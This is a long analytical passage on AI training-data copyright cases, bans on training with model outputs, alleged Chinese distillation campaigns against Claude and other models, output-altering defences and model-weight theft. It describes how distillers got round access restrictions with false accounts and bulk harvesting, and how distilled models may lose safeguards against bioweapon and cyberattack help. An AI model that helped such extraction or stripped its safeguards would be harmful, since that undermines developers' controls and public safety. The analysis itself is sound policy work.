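AI companies have also allegedly trained on material from one another's services. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites news reports that OpenAI trained on material from Google's YouTube, and that a researcher left Google because the company was training on the output of an OpenAI model. Google denied the second report.

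### The lawsuits over training

American copyright law allows some copying without permission, under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the work. Purpose and market effect have mattered most in the AI cases. Copying is easier to defend when it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose, as when a search engine copies web pages to index them.

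In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled in June 2025 that the training was "spectacularly" transformative and therefore fair use. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he held that it had no right to download millions of pirated copies and keep them in a permanent library.

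Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated copies. American law generally sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per work, depending largely on how deliberate the infringement was. For the roughly 482,000 books in the case, that comes to between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book, and owners have claimed 91 percent of the books. The administrators of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement expected to send the first payments by 15 November.

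Anthropic's settlement was a penalty for pirating books, not a fee for training on them. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could have lawfully trained on the same books by buying a copy of each, which would have cost about $10 million at perhaps $20 a copy. Authors would get nothing from copies bought second-hand.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also found the training highly transformative, but he gave more weight to market harm, of which the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence. He suggested that others might win by showing that AI models flood the market with competing books, a theory called market dilution. Sag (2026), a law professor who has long argued that training of this kind is fair use, stresses in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that this part of the opinion did not decide the case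 and that the judge wrote it without hearing arguments on the point.

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling against Ross Intelligence as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross, a startup founded by three University of Toronto students, wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from court judgments. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for its research service, Westlaw. The lower court found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes.

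Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters, and did so to compete with it directly. It advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ross's system only retrieved existing text, so the ruling may not extend to models that write their own. But if all three decisions stand, a company's defence will depend heavily on whether the system it trains replaces the work it copied.

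The largest case is still undecided. It consists of a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles and rarely repeat them. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, about one in 830,000. The count comes from one side's expert and includes only exact repetition. The publishers also complain that ChatGPT competes with them, which it can do without repeating their articles verbatim.

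The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told Stein that companies can already buy licences for training and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag replies that licensing can work for millions of works, as it does in music, but not for billions, and that the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of what frontier models need. Both could be right, since a company can negotiate with Reddit or a newspaper but not with everyone who has posted online. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not.

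The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in its copyright fight with publishers on 1 September, partly on grounds of national interest. It warned that paid licensing would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also argued that licence fees would leave the field to the largest technology companies, because few others could pay. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with Recital 106 of the European Union's AI Act, which is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under looser copyright rules elsewhere.

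### What the companies closed

OpenAI became more secretive as its models improved. It released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept those of GPT-3 private. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and the makeup of its training data, citing competition and safety. But OpenAI released some smaller open-weight models in 2025, and Meta published the weights of its Llama models. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude private.

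The companies also use contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit customers from using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI." Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are broader and prohibit customers from using its services to "develop any products or services that compete with our Services", which includes training AI models. Both companies also restrict automated collection of their models' answers, although they gathered much of their own training text through automated collection.

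Both companies may train on a customer's conversations unless the customer opts out, but they prohibit customers from using their output to build a competitor.

### Whether the ban is binding

OpenAI and Anthropic each give the customer whatever rights the company has in its models' output, "if any". There may be none, because a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that American copyright requires a human author. The company probably owns no part of the text, though a customer who rewrites or arranges it may own those contributions.

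Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that a company can use a contract to control something it does not own. They compare such a company to a dictionary publisher that tries to tell readers how to use the words they learned from it. They think model weights may also lack copyright, because the numbers are arguably functional, like the steps of a procedure. Trade secret law may still protect weights that a company keeps private.

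The biggest legal obstacle to enforcing these restrictions is probably preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state laws that create much the same right. Contract law is state law, and a court that enforces a contract against copying text Congress has left free for everyone has arguably created a private copyright. The lyrics website Genius, whose terms forbade commercial copying, sued Google for displaying song lyrics that Genius had transcribed but did not own. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that copyright law overrode the contract claim. Judge William Alsup rejected claims by the social network X over the copying of its users' posts for a similar reason in 2024. A judge had reasoned similarly in 1865, when he refused to enforce American publishers' "courtesy of the trade".

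A contract binds only the people who accept it. If a customer posts a model's answers online and a stranger trains on them, the company has no agreement with the stranger. Henderson and Lemley expect little help from federal laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks. They also think a ban on competing would fare worse in court than a ban on harmful uses. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts under such terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. They suspect the companies know the terms are weak.

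There are also good arguments for enforcing these restrictions. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. The listings had no copyright, but a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only those who agree to it. Courts in different parts of the country still disagree about whether such licences are enforceable, so the outcome of an AI case could depend on where a company sues.

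A company can also enforce the ban without going to court, by closing the account of anyone who breaks it. It does not need to own the output to refuse further service. Large corporate customers probably obey the terms anyway, since losing access would hurt them more than breaking the terms could help. Someone who opened accounts under false names would have a weaker defence, because the company could bring a claim for deception, which is separate from a claim for copying.

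Henderson and Lemley accept that if AI companies' terms of use are unenforceable, the companies have fewer tools against people who misuse their models, for example to spread disinformation. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid, partly because the terms also discourage honest research and competition.

Thomson Reuters won against Ross because it owned the copyright in its headnotes. A startup that trained a rival to Claude on Claude's answers would be doing much the same thing with the same aim, but Anthropic, like other AI companies, would probably have no copyright in the answers to enforce.

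### The charge of hypocrisy

Henderson and Lemley argue that companies that trained on content scraped from others now want to prevent the same thing from happening to them.

The companies reply that training on millions of public pages teaches a model general patterns of language and facts, and that the result is a new kind of product. But they say that someone who uses false accounts to collect a rival's answers in bulk is taking the rival's product and skipping the research. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this.

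Critics answer that authors also set conditions when they published their work, and that the AI companies ignored those conditions. They add that a customer who pays for a model's answers has treated its developer better than the AI companies treated most authors.

| | Training on people's writing | Training on a rival model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the text | Authors and publishers, for most of it | Probably nobody |
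| How the copier gets it | Public web pages, bought books, pirate libraries | Ordinary accounts, sometimes false ones |
| What the source receives | Usually nothing, sometimes a licence fee or settlement | The normal price of the service, if there is one |
| What the copier makes | A general-purpose model | A similar model for the same customers |

The last row supports the AI companies' position. Ross lost because it built a direct substitute, so a company can argue without contradiction that training on novels is fair and training on a competitor's answers is not. The argument is weaker for news, because a chatbot that summarises the day's events may replace a visit to the newspaper's website.

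The way some AI companies obtained their training text supports their critics. A company that took books from pirate libraries is badly placed to complain about others using false accounts to harvest its answers. Anthropic can now reply that it paid $1.5 billion for its piracy, while companies that harvest its answers have so far risked little more than losing their accounts.

The companies' reply also justifies a much narrower ban than the one they wrote. Rules against false accounts and bulk harvesting would deal with the conduct they describe, but the current terms also prohibit a small company that signs up under its own name and pays full price from using some of the answers to help train a competing product. The charge of hypocrisy is fair against that part of the terms, but much weaker against the complaint about fraud.

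Someone who dislikes the double standard could conclude that training on others' text and training on a model's outputs should both be free, or that both should require permission. The Justice Department's argument about competition supports free training in both cases, since a rule against training on leading models' outputs could keep small companies out of the market, just as licence fees could. But if a rival could copy a frontier model cheaply and immediately, some protection would be essential, as even Bessen and Maskin accept.

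### How far this fits the sequence

AI companies have roughly followed the copy-then-protect sequence by training on other people's text, building something new and then restricting copying of it. The main difference is that they kept copying after they began protecting their own work. OpenAI's terms of March 2023, less than four months after it launched ChatGPT, already banned using its output to develop competing models (OpenAI, 2023), and the company still defends its right to train on other people's text. The closest precedent is the early American patent system, which protected American inventors but left foreign inventions free to copy.

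The text that AI companies trained on was also raw material rather than technology. The technology came largely from published research, above all a 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design, which it didn't have to steal because Google had published it. The companies later stopped publishing comparable details of their own best models, which fits the pattern of copying first and protecting later better than their use of books does.

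Countries tightened their rules by changing the law. AI companies wrote their own restrictions without needing a vote, but they may not be able to enforce them. The American government is defending free copying of text for reasons close to those of the early republic, which wanted industry to grow and didn't want to pay for other people's work. The people who went unpaid in 1790 were mostly foreigners, but many are now American, so the United States bears much of the cost of the copying as well as getting the benefit.

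Copying clearly helped AI companies move faster, since nobody could have trained these models without an enormous amount of text. Its effect on writers is much less clear. Judge Chhabria saw too little evidence of harm to rule against Meta, but one lawsuit does not show that there was none. Researchers could check whether, after 2022, publication fell more for writing that chatbots replace easily, such as travel guides, than for writing they replace less easily. They would have to count only human work, which is getting harder to do.

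The ban on training with outputs probably slows some competitors, mainly those that obey it. A small American company with legal advice will avoid the risk, while a foreign company that American courts cannot easily reach has less reason to comply.

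## Chinese distillation of American AI models

An American contract is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing or Hangzhou, so the ban on training with a rival's outputs was never likely to stop Chinese AI companies. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six of them of building their models mainly by distilling American ones. China's government called the practice normal. People who study Chinese AI disagree about how much of its progress came from distillation. For predicting what would happen if distillation stopped, that question matters more than whether the companies did anything wrong.

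### What a distilled model learns

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the usual method in 2015. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next word *w* a probability *q(w)*, and the student gives it a probability *p(w)*. Training reduces

loss = −Σ q(w) × log p(w)

where the sum runs over all the words. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

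A company that buys answers from a rival's model usually sees only the words, not the probabilities the model assigned to them. But if that model, the teacher, would continue a sentence with "because" 80 percent of the time and "although" 20 percent, a thousand answers to similar questions will contain roughly 800 of the first and 200 of the second. The model trained on them, the student, can still learn the proportions, which is one reason distillers collect so many answers. They also need varied questions, because the student comes to resemble the teacher only on the kinds of question they asked.

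The most useful outputs for distillation are reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. A student model trained on them can learn the steps as well as the answer, and it may need surprisingly few examples. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, at Stanford and elsewhere, trained an open-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. The Alibaba model must already have known most of the mathematics, since 1,000 examples could hardly have taught it.

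In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) studied what a student model learns from such traces. They trained a small Meta model on a larger teacher model's reasoning and measured which sentences in 128 traces each model paid most attention to. For maths problems, the overlap between the two models' top five sentences rose from 33 to 41 percent after training. Many of the influential sentences stated a plan or identified a mistake. Training brought the student somewhat closer to the teacher in which steps it focused on, although most of the overlap existed beforehand.

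Distillers can also have the teacher model grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude do this using set criteria. The grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a good grade. Distillers also use teacher models to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

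Distillation does not transfer the teacher's training methods. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that nobody can simply distil reinforcement learning environments, the infrastructure to run them at scale, or the algorithms that combine them. An environment is a practice setting with tasks and an automatic check on the results. A company that has Claude write its tasks does get part of an environment from the teacher, but it still has to build the rest and make it run on thousands of chips. Its engineers do not learn how the teacher's developers did this, just as East German engineers who copied Western chips did not learn how Western firms had designed them.

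A distilled model does not necessarily gain the full ability of the model it learned from. American officials accuse the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In July 2026 American and British government institutes tested K3 on 41 hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. Hacking is an extreme case, though, because Fable's safeguards hide much of that ability from customers, leaving a distiller little to copy.

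Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop a model from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

### The advisory of September 2026

The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) on 8 September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. A token is a word or part of a word. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and alleged that the companies broke the terms of use by getting around American limits on access.

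The agencies' most important claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company that distills extensively does not necessarily depend on it, and the agencies gave no estimate of how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models to train V3 and R1, but most of the twelve came out after both were out. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

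| Models on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used, so it is hard to date them.

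DeepSeek could have used the eight models from 2025 to train only later versions of its own models. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews came out early enough to be used for the May update. The agencies say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until the end of September.

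R1 became famous for its reasoning, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not reasoning models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was available from September 2024 but is not on the list. The list is therefore weak evidence that the original R1 learned to reason from American models, though it could be accurate about the updates.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research. The distilled data would probably have added little. At 2,000 tokens an answer and $15 per million tokens, the list price of a mid-range Claude model, a million answers would cost $30,000. The larger saving comes from not having to repeat research that the American companies paid for.

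The agencies make a more specific case against Moonshot. They say it extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and GPT-4o data for the earlier Kimi K2. But they also list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone download and use it, which mixes ordinary use with the conduct they object to.

### What the American companies reported

The agencies' accusations followed a series of reports by AI companies. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security. Later that month Anthropic published figures for three companies, and it has since raised those figures considerably.

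| When Anthropic reported | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |
| September 2026 | All five campaigns together | Nearly 200 million |

The June figure comes from a letter reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The September figures come from Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The September figures may include exchanges that Anthropic had already reported, so adding the rows together could count some exchanges twice.

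Anthropic says that it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, and traced DeepSeek's to specific researchers. By its account, DeepSeek asked for step-by-step reasoning and for answers on politically sensitive topics that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and on using software tools.

MiniMax is the clearest example of how closely a distiller can follow its source. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its requests to the new model. By comparison, Zeiss in East Germany had waited nineteen months for its sample chip.

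These reports deserve some caution because Anthropic has not published the underlying data and gains if the government acts against its cheaper rivals. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connected the dispute to how well Anthropic could defend its lead as it prepared to go public. But Anthropic can see its own customers' requests, and no outsider is better placed to count them.

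### The Chinese reply

The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

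The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies accept that it can be legitimate. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because some Chinese developers allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly permits anyone, including American startups, to train other models on its outputs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competitors that way. The ministry has a better argument on legality, since the American companies' bans may be hard to enforce in court.

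DeepSeek had answered part of the accusation a year earlier. During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged training the underlying model on web pages, which by then contained a lot of AI-written text. This reply fits the problem with the agencies' dates, but it does not cover the later versions or other American models.

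### How much of the progress came from distillation

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that distillation explains less of China's AI progress than many people in Washington believe. He accepts that it helps Chinese companies give their models a start in reasoning, but he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and credits Moonshot itself with developing its method for making many AI agents work together. He concludes that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

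Lambert goes further in Interconnects, saying distillation is not the major factor. His example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which roughly matched the best public American models on coding tests in August 2026. Z.AI kept GLM-5.2's base model and used much more computing power for reinforcement learning, with more varied tasks.

He offers other explanations for why the gap looks small. Z.AI probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so comparing public models understates the gap. The American companies almost certainly have much better models that they have not released. Chinese companies may also be buying practice tasks from the same American suppliers that OpenAI and Anthropic use. GLM-5.3 works only with text, so Z.AI could concentrate on fewer skills.

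The agencies, by contrast, say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. Both accounts could be true. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens. If the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about one fifty-thousandth of that. Claude's answers were too few to have supplied V3's general knowledge, but they could have mattered in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can change how a model works through a problem.

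No one seems to have directly measured how much distillation narrows the gap. The closest evidence comes from American companies' efforts to make it harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If that is right, Lambert may be underestimating distillation. But Z.AI still released another model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three or four times larger. Together, these events fit Fedasiuk's prediction of a slowdown better than the agencies' claim about the core, although the evidence rests largely on one anonymous source.

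Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag competitors by up to nine months. That estimate combines the effects of export controls, China's less mature chips and the distillation crackdown, so it does not isolate the effect of distillation.

A better test would compare skills, as the study of the Stasi's files compared industries. Anthropic and OpenAI know which skills each Chinese company targeted and when. If distillation is the core of the strategy, Chinese models should have improved fastest in the most targeted skills, and their progress in those skills should slow most as access gets harder. If Lambert is right, the difference between these skills and others should be small.

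### Sanctions and a bill in Congress

Osmonbekov points out that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. H.R. 8283, a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would have the government identify foreign companies that extract the capabilities of closed American models and punish them, including with sanctions. Because the bill covers only closed models, distilling an open-weight model such as GPT-oss would presumably remain allowed.

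Fedasiuk thinks the US government already has the legal powers it needs. He would use them against companies that commit large-scale fraud to get access to the models, but he would not ban distillation, because he thinks a ban would be unenforceable and would mainly protect two or three leading companies from everyone else.

The Trump administration has threatened more action than it has taken. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to a page from Fudan University in Shanghai. On 21 July, after the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that had built their models on "theft".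 He said the government was finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model's text, might also reach another model through the AI-written text common on the open web, so finding one would not prove deliberate distillation.

The main sanction available is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. According to Benedict Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, the government nearly added DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese company on the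 list for distillation.

Such a listing might not stop a company from producing new models. Z.AI already faced American sanctions, as Reuters noted in February 2026, for reasons unrelated to distillation, and it still went on to produce GLM-5.3.

Controls on computing power may have more effect. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November sets licence requirements aimed at Chinese companies that use large numbers of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. The rule could also reduce distillation if, as Anthropic argues, distilling at scale requires advanced chips.

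### Changing the answers

AI companies can also make their models' answers less useful for training. Many already show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. In October 2026, according to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that helped them extract reasoning. It also separated its models from one another more strictly.

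The three agencies recommend a more aggressive step, to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less. Researchers have tried several methods. One changes the probabilities of the teacher's next words so that its reasoning becomes poor training material, but the text often turns ungrammatical or repetitive. Another retrains the teacher's last layer, which can make it change the subject abruptly. Hartman and colleagues point out that visible damage annoys honest customers and lets distillers discard the spoiled text.

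Their own method deletes a limited number of the most influential sentences from a reasoning trace after the model has finished writing it. It removes plans and self-corrections first and leaves the final answer unchanged. Students trained on the edited traces did worse on three reasoning tests. Deleting more sentences protects the teacher better but makes the editing easier to notice. The experiments used small models, with teachers of 7 to 12 billion parameters and students of 1 to 3 billion, so the results are only a rough guide to what would happen with a frontier model.

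Altered answers would also harm anyone a company wrongly suspected. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to test a model looks a lot like a distiller, and under the agencies' advice would get worse answers without being told. Anthropic said in February that it was developing measures that would not degrade service for legitimate customers, but that seems hard to guarantee if it can mistake them for distillers.

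Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win this contest. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that the defences can at least slow distillers down, although distillers will probably adapt.

### Why Chinese companies release their weights

All six accused companies have released open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Chinese companies turned to open weights soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and many first built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Meta allowed this, so some of the industry's early copying was undisputed.

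Releasing the weights of an expensive model suits a challenger. A foreign customer that distrusts a Chinese supplier can run the model on its own computers and send no data to China. Other firms can host the model, which helps a developer that is short of chips. Z.AI also earns money from installing its models on customers' premises, and Lambert cites reports that its revenue has reached an annual rate of $1 billion.

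Investors seem to approve. Z.AI's shares rose 32.8 percent the day it launched GLM-5.2, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. Its subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Some of the rise was probably luck, because Washington had just ordered American companies to suspend their top models overseas.

Users benefit most obviously. Chen and Li reported that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models were used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to early September 2026. OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so this is better evidence about price-conscious developers than about the whole market.

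Many of these users are American. Nearly 200 American startups asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that American companies should "absolutely" use them. Nvidia gains from cheap models because it sells chips to whoever runs them. The title of Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) suggests that the dispute has split the industry.

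OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to lose, since a free model limits what they can charge for a similar one. Lambert thinks they have tolerated this because demand for their own models is still enormous. He also expects Chinese companies to gain an advantage if improving a model comes to depend on user data, because they release their models sooner. American companies might respond by doing more research, as German chemical firms may have done when American rivals used their patents, or by shortening the safety tests that delay their releases.

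Some Chinese companies are already holding back weights. In August 2026 Z.AI announced that selected security partners would test GLM-5.3 first, and that it would delay publishing the weights until after safety evaluations. Z.AI had rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model had also become much better at exploiting them, which the company had not intended.

Alibaba's choices look more commercial. In 2025 it kept the weights of its largest Qwen models private while publishing smaller ones, much as OpenAI does. Peng and colleagues' theory is that countries protect technology once they have something to lose. By that theory, Chinese developers would keep more weights private as their models improve, and would start to object when others distil their closed models. If they do object, a Beijing court may side with them, as one did with Douyin over copied weights.

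## What stolen model weights would give the thief

Copying a rival's weights would give a company the model itself, rather than the imitation it gets by distilling the model. Nobody had publicly reported a theft of a frontier model's weights by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a spy would keep quiet and a victim might not notice, or might not want investors to know. For example, the public learned how much technology East Germany stole only because one database survived.

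The closest public examples to a theft of frontier model weights are leaks. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its first LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Neither leak involved a frontier model, but outsiders ran the leaked models without help from their developers.

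### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The closest case to a theft of model weights that American prosecutors have proved is against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model. The department's list does not include any model weights.

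While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Business Today (2026) reports that he also applied to a Chinese government talent programme.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Stealing trade secrets is a crime whoever benefits. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and the maximum sentence is 15 years a count instead of 10. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction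 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Judge Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. He concluded that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), but by then Ding had already copied the documents. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Writing for other lawyers in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026) conclude from the case that the timing of a theft, and even the thief's ineptitude, can help the defence by undermining proof that a foreign government was meant to benefit.

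Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

The documents Ding took explained how to build the machinery that trains a model, which makes them almost the opposite of model weights. To use the documents, Zhisuan would have needed chip designers, software engineers and a factory able to make advanced chips.

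### What is in the weights

A language model is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Software turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, runs the lists through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and gives every possible next word a probability. The weights are the numbers the software multiplies by. They hold nearly everything the model learned in training, from grammar to how to find mistakes in a program, though researchers can only partly explain how the weights do this. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes.

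*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes weights as holding a developer's investment "in a compact, executable form". Unlike earlier stolen technology, a trained model has the skill in the file. Winthrop Chemical, by contrast, had Bayer's machines but not the people who could run them. The thief also needs code to run the model. Free software can run models with a standard design, but engineers would need some time to get a more unusual one running.

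Stolen weights do not include the training data, apart from fragments the model may have memorised. The thief also does not get the training code, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, the staff who know how to make the next model, or the records of failed experiments. Those records are probably very valuable, since they would save another team from repeating the failures.

A thief could recover some of what the weights don't include. Unlike a customer, someone with the weights can generate unlimited output and see all the probabilities and the full reasoning, which makes the copy an ideal teacher for distillation. The thief could also train the copy further. Frontier models are good at programming, so the copy could help write some of the missing training code. Skilled engineers would get much more out of these methods than a criminal gang would.

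### Chips and export controls

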